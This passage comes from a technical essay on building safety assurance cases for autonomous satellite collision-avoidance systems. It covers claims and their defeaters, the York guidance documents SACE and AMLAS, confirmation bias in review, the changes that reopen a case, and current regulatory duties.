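The 1 percent limit is illustrative. Without some limit, a policy could create new risks and still pass because it removed larger old ones. If the current process leaves a total risk of 0.10, and the policy has a residual risk of 0.04 and an induced risk of 0.03, the total falls to 0.07. But some of the induced risk falls on the satellites of other operators, who had no say. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with self-driving cars, where engineers judge whether a risk is acceptable but passengers and other road users bear it.

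The words "under each listed fault" matter because an average can hide a bad result. Suppose 1 percent of the satellite's risk arises while its link is down. With the link up, the policy leaves 5 percent of the risk and the current process leaves 10 percent. With the link down, the policy leaves 90 percent and the current process leaves 30 percent. Overall, the policy leaves about 6 percent and the current process about 10 percent, so the policy looks much better even though it leaves three times as much risk when the link is down.

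Comparing the system with the human process is fair only if both face the same faults and receive the same late messages. Even then, a poor human process is easy to outperform, so the case should also state the remaining risk as an absolute number. There may be no agreed limit for that risk. Hawkins and colleagues mention a British consultation that offered the public three ways to compare a self-driving car with a human driver, and none won a majority.

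### Six claims and what would defeat them

The top claim is too broad to test directly. The table divides it into six smaller claims, with illustrative numbers for the research satellite.

| Part | Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | No more than 1 percent of debris positions turn out to be over four stated standard deviations from the prediction | Several years of predictions compared with later tracking, sorted by data age and solar activity | The share rises to 3 percent during solar storms |
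| Policy | With errors of that size, the policy's choices meet both limits in the top claim | Closed-loop simulation of the policy and the current process on the same conjunctions | A type of conjunction that occurs every month pushes induced risk above the limit |
| Execution | The satellite makes the burn the policy chose, on time, and no other | Tests on the flight computer and small practice burns in orbit | A canceled burn fires after the computer restarts |
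| Coordination | The satellite never relies on another satellite staying put unless that satellite's operator has agreed | Broken-link tests against several stand-ins for the other operator | Both satellites burn after a late acknowledgment |
| Fallback | For each combination of faults, a stored burn lowers the risk or a person takes over in time in at least 99 percent of runs | Simulations with combined faults, and unannounced handover drills | The link fails while the data are old, and the stored burn's screening expires before the satellite may use it |
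| Monitoring in service | The operator detects a broken assumption and suspends the affected permission before a second bad burn | False data planted during silent running, with a record of how long detection takes | A planted bias leads to ten proposed burns before anyone notices |

The top claim holds in ordinary conditions if the real errors are no larger than the simulated ones, the policy's choices meet the limits in simulation, and the satellite carries out those choices. The coordination and fallback claims extend it to the listed faults, and monitoring keeps it true over time. The argument assumes that the simulator's mix of conjunctions resembles the real one. It also leaves out fragments too small for the catalog, which neither the policy nor the current process can avoid.

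The defeater in the fallback row applies to the research satellite, whose envelope has this gap, so its case fails as it stands. The designers could change the envelope and repeat the tests. They could also narrow the top claim to exclude that combination of faults, which would make the argument valid again but leave the satellite no safer. If the combination is rare enough, they could instead leave the gap open and count its risk in the total. The case should record which option they chose and why.

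The handover drills need to be unannounced because people are worse at taking over than designers tend to expect. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which a driver needed about 35 seconds to steer an autonomous car steadily after taking control. They add that monitoring is dull, that people lose skills they rarely use, and that the system usually hands over when the situation is already difficult. A satellite analyst has hours instead of seconds, but may have to understand an unfamiliar conjunction during a storm. A drill announced the day before would not test most of these difficulties.

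### Where forecast accuracy enters

Accurate forecasts support the first claim only if their stated uncertainties are also accurate. A good score in a contest like ESA's would not be enough.

Two of the other claims also depend indirectly on the covariance. The policy claim relies on a simulator whose tracking errors match the forecaster's real ones. The fallback claim relies on a stored burn large enough to clear the region where the debris might be, and the covariance determines the size of that region. If the covariances are too small, all three claims fail.

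Forecast accuracy doesn't support the execution, coordination or monitoring claims, because it doesn't show that a canceled burn stays canceled, that another operator received a message, or that someone will notice when a data supplier changes its methods.

SACE has a useful way of making this separation. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish understanding a situation from deciding what to do about it. When a robot detects an object in its path, that is understanding, and whether it slows down or turns is a decision. They recommend listing what is really there, what the system believes and what it could do, then working out the result of each combination. For a satellite, part of the list might look like this:

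| Real situation | System's belief | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris will hit | Debris will hit | Screened burn in time | Safe |
| Debris will hit | Debris will hit | Wait past the commitment point | Collision |
| Debris will hit | Debris will miss | Stay | Collision |
| Debris will miss | Debris will miss | Routine burn into another satellite's new path | Collision |
| Debris will miss | Debris will hit | Screened burn away from it | Safe, but wastes propellant |

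Three of the five rows end in a collision. In two of them, the system's prediction about the debris was correct, so a better forecaster would prevent only the other collision.

Engineers can measure how much forecast errors add to the policy's total risk by rerunning the policy in simulation with the correct orbits in place of the forecasts. If total risk falls from 0.07 to 0.04, forecast errors account for 0.03, and the other 0.04 would remain even with a perfect forecaster. If induced risk is still above 0.01 in the second run, the policy itself has to change.

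### York's guidance for the component and for the whole system

SACE comes from the University of York, which also publishes the best-known guidance for assuring a machine learning component. That guidance first appeared in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in more detail.

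AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its requirements, managing its data, training it, verifying it and deploying it. Paterson and colleagues apply all six to a stop-sign detector. The car has to stop in time, so they require the detector to find a sign in 95 percent of video frames within 80 meters, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 meters of its true position. They translate these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 on a single standard score for object detectors, and ask for a justification that a detector with that score meets all three.

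A learned satellite forecaster would need the same translation. The operator would start with a requirement for the satellite, such as "don't dismiss a dangerous conjunction because the covariance is too small", and use it to derive a limit on how often errors may exceed the stated uncertainty. A developer who starts with a score instead may choose one that is easy to improve but has little to do with safety.

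The AMLAS criteria for training data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. These will be hard to meet for a satellite collision forecaster. Dangerous conjunctions are rare, so there are few examples to train on, and even fewer once some are set aside for testing. Paterson and colleagues warn that a model may also perform worse after deployment, because small onboard computers often store the model's numbers less precisely. They recommend repeating the verification on the hardware that will run the model.

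The method assumes that someone has already given the component the right requirements. A forecaster could meet every requirement and still feed a policy that never screens its burns. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining AMLAS with system-level guidance such as SACE.

SACE begins with the whole system and has eight stages. Its top claim is that the system is safe throughout its operational life, and this divides into one claim about operation inside the defined conditions and another about operation outside them. The defined conditions closely match a permission envelope. SACE also includes a "reduced operating domain", which is a smaller set of conditions for when something has failed, and a minimum-risk strategy for when the system has left its approved conditions altogether.

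For spacecraft, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a safe mode, in which a satellite that has lost contact turns its solar panels to the sun and listens for commands. This keeps the satellite alive but doesn't change its orbit, so an ordinary safe mode can't serve as a fallback for a conjunction.

SACE also calls for evidence that the system can detect when it is leaving its approved conditions. The research satellite can easily check the age of its data. Checking whether a covariance is sound is harder, and the result could change with every new message. Hawkins and colleagues suggest safety margins, and a delay before the system treats itself as back within its approved conditions.

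| | AMLAS | SACE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One machine learning component | A whole autonomous system |
| Main claim | The component meets the safety requirements given to it | The system is sufficiently safe inside and outside its approved conditions |
| Takes as given | Those requirements are correct | Someone has defined "sufficiently safe" |
| Leaves to others | The safety of the rest of the system | Machine learning components, safety work after deployment, and the added risks of several systems working together |
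| Most useful here for | Forecaster | Policy, execution and fallback |

Neither SACE nor AMLAS fully covers two claims in the satellite's case, coordination and monitoring in service. SACE addresses how a system interacts with others around it, but not the added problems of collaboration, such as when two constellations use a shared board. It also covers only work done before deployment, and AMLAS includes monitoring only for the learned component. An operator who followed both documents carefully could still produce a weak case on these two points, where satellites differ most from cars and robots.

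AMLAS and the 2024 machine learning handbook from the ECSS, Europe's space standards body, apply to the forecaster only if the forecaster uses machine learning. The handbook is guidance, not a binding standard. A system that uses the 1992 formula and a fixed threshold needs neither document, but it still needs the other five claims. AMLAS fits a learned policy less well because it mainly addresses models trained on labeled examples, and a policy usually learns by trial and error. Researchers who applied AMLAS to one such system, which recommends drug doses for sepsis, found it hard to define what the component had to do to be safe.

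### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms of assurance cases. Engineers get too little guidance on building a good argument, the cases are prone to confirmation bias, their value depends on the regulatory culture, and they handle confidence and uncertainty poorly.

Confirmation bias is the most serious of these for an operator that wants to automate, because the team knows the conclusion before it starts writing the case. If 3 of 100 fault tests fail, the engineers will look for reasons why those 3 were unrealistic, and they may well find some. Nobody has the same motive to ask whether the 97 passes were unrealistic, so the finished case can be misleading even if every statement in it is true.

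The usual response is to have people who didn't build the system search for defeaters. Paterson and colleagues require a separate team to handle the verification data, and want it to look for difficult but realistic cases with an "adversarial mindset". SACE suggests having an independent reviewer check the list of hazardous situations. For a satellite, the reviewers should be able to run the simulator and change its error models, because a mistake in those models would affect nearly every result.

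It also helps to write down which findings would defeat each claim before the tests begin, as in the last column of the table of six claims. An engineer who has agreed in advance that a burn firing after cancellation defeats the execution claim can't easily call it a minor anomaly later.

Two independent review teams can even give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose the first finds 12 defeaters, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all there are:

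total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different defeaters between them, which leaves about 4 that neither found, according to the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. This estimate is probably too low, because a defeater that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

The operator normally chooses and pays the reviewers. If it didn't, I would expect independent review to fix much of the bias, but not all of it.

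Reviewers who depend on the operator for future contracts have a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for a regulator or an insurer to hire them.

The criticism about confidence is harder to answer. Suppose reviewers are 95 percent sure of each of the six claims. If their doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is only

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

To be 95 percent sure of all six, they would have to be more than 99 percent sure of each. The doubts may overlap, which would raise the combined figure, but six well-supported claims can still lead to a weak conclusion. These percentages are also judgments, and they are easy to forget when a diagram shows evidence beneath every claim.

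### What reopens the case

An assurance case describes one system in one environment. If either changes, some of the evidence may no longer apply.

| Change | What it can make false | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The number of needless burns, and so the induced risk | Comparison with the current process, and tests of how neighbors react |
| Forecasting model | The error sizes in the simulator | Checks against later tracking, then the closed-loop simulation |
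| Thruster | The size, accuracy and latest time of a burn | Hardware tests, commitment point and stored burns |
| Orbital shell | The mix of conjunctions and how fast data age | Encounter model and every age limit in the envelope |
| Data supplier | The covariances, and whether two sources are independent | Error histories and tests with conflicting sources |
| Neighboring fleet | Who else may move, and how quickly | Coordination tests with a new stand-in, including three-satellite conjunctions |

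These changes need to be simulated even when they look like improvements. A lower threshold can raise the induced risk, even though it seems more cautious. A new forecasting model may be more accurate on average but worse in the few conjunctions that matter.

A new thruster can affect nearly every part of the assurance case. If it delivers 5 percent less push than planned, a burn of 4 centimeters per second made six hours ahead leaves the satellite about 130 meters short of its planned position. If the operator switches to electric thrusters that need two days to complete the maneuver, the commitment point moves from 6 hours before closest approach to 48. Data that are 10 hours old when the system decides would then be 58 hours old at closest approach, instead of 16.

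Moving a satellite to a lower shell also changes its workload. By Hejduk and Snow's counts, a satellite at 350 to 500 kilometers has about seven times as many conjunctions with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 as one at 600 to 800 kilometers. A satellite limited to two unsupervised burns a month might almost never reach that limit in the higher orbit but reach it regularly in the lower one.

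A new neighboring fleet is the easiest change to miss, because nothing on the operator's own satellite is different. SpaceX reports that, after launch screening ends, the military can take between a day and several weeks to catalog new satellites and screen them for conjunctions. SpaceX reduces the danger by releasing its own satellites at about 300 kilometers, below most others, and by arranging temporary catalog numbers so that it can share their trajectories early. It says many operators don't make such arrangements. Whoever maintains the assurance case should therefore watch launch schedules and license applications as well as conjunction messages.

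Data suppliers can also change their methods without telling anyone. Oktenli wants every alert to carry the age of its data, the version of the model, the source of the covariance and any important assumptions. Software could then suspend a permission when an alert lists an unfamiliar model version. This safeguard will become more necessary as more operators share a supplier. By August 2026 the civilian warning service TraCSS had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, so one change to its calculations could make many operators reopen their assurance cases on the same day.

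Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring that an operator would need. Online monitoring checks during use whether a component still meets its requirements, while offline monitoring checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. In one medical trial, an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers hadn't listed this as a hazard, so they had to go back to their hazard analysis. Similarly, a satellite's online checks might show that every covariance is sound even though a new fleet in a nearby orbit has made the coordination claim false.

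Engineers can reopen the case without starting again if each claim records the evidence and assumptions it depends on. They can then trace a change to the claims it affects and repeat only the tests that support them. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes building the whole development process around a case that changes with the system, and demonstrates the method on an underwater vehicle. Until the new tests are complete, the operator should suspend the affected rows of the permission envelope and have a person approve the burns they cover. It should also set an expiry date for the case, so that slow, unnoticed changes still lead to a review.

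### What the law and the agencies require

Most of the duties satellite operators already have regarding collisions are to share information, report and respond to warnings.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted debris rules in 2020 that required license applicants to certify that they would assess the risk after a conjunction warning and reduce it if necessary. Applicants also had to describe how well their satellites could maneuver. In 2025 the FCC proposed a broad rewrite of its satellite licensing rules, so an applicant has to check which version is in force.

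Individual licenses can add further conditions. SpaceX publishes its maneuver counts because it volunteered to report twice a year, and the FCC wrote that commitment into its 2021 and 2022 license orders. On collision avoidance, the FCC asks for the number of conjunctions, the number that led to a maneuver or coordination, and any difficulties. That question doesn't cover how much risk the maneuvers removed or created. SpaceX says few other operators have to report their maneuvers.

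NASA requires its own missions to follow its directive on conjunctions, NPR 8079.1, while its handbook offers outside operators examples of responsible practice. Newman and Hejduk advise designers of autonomous satellites to share each predicted trajectory with the military screening service and send the resulting messages up to the satellite. They point out that this works only if the plans of other nearby satellites are also published and don't change at short notice. An assurance case should list that condition among the assumptions of its coordination claim.

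The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. Its original text would require satellite operators to subscribe to a collision avoidance service and would also cover foreign operators that serve the EU market. Parliament and the member states can change the text before it becomes law.

An operator could meet all of these duties without ever testing its maneuver policy as a whole. It could publish accurate trajectories, equip its satellites with good thrusters, subscribe to a warning service and respond to every alert, while its software steered satellites into new conjunctions. Sharing data makes the coordination claim easier to support, and being able to maneuver is necessary for the execution claim, but neither shows that the policy lowers total risk.

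Some other industries do have to make that kind of argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked makers of infusion pumps to submit assurance cases as part of approval. Aviation was less settled when *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reviewed it. A NASA report had called an assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning didn't explicitly mention assurance cases.

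A satellite operator that wants permission for independent execution could offer its assurance case to the regulator without waiting for such a rule. SpaceX first offered its reports voluntarily, and they later became part of its licenses.
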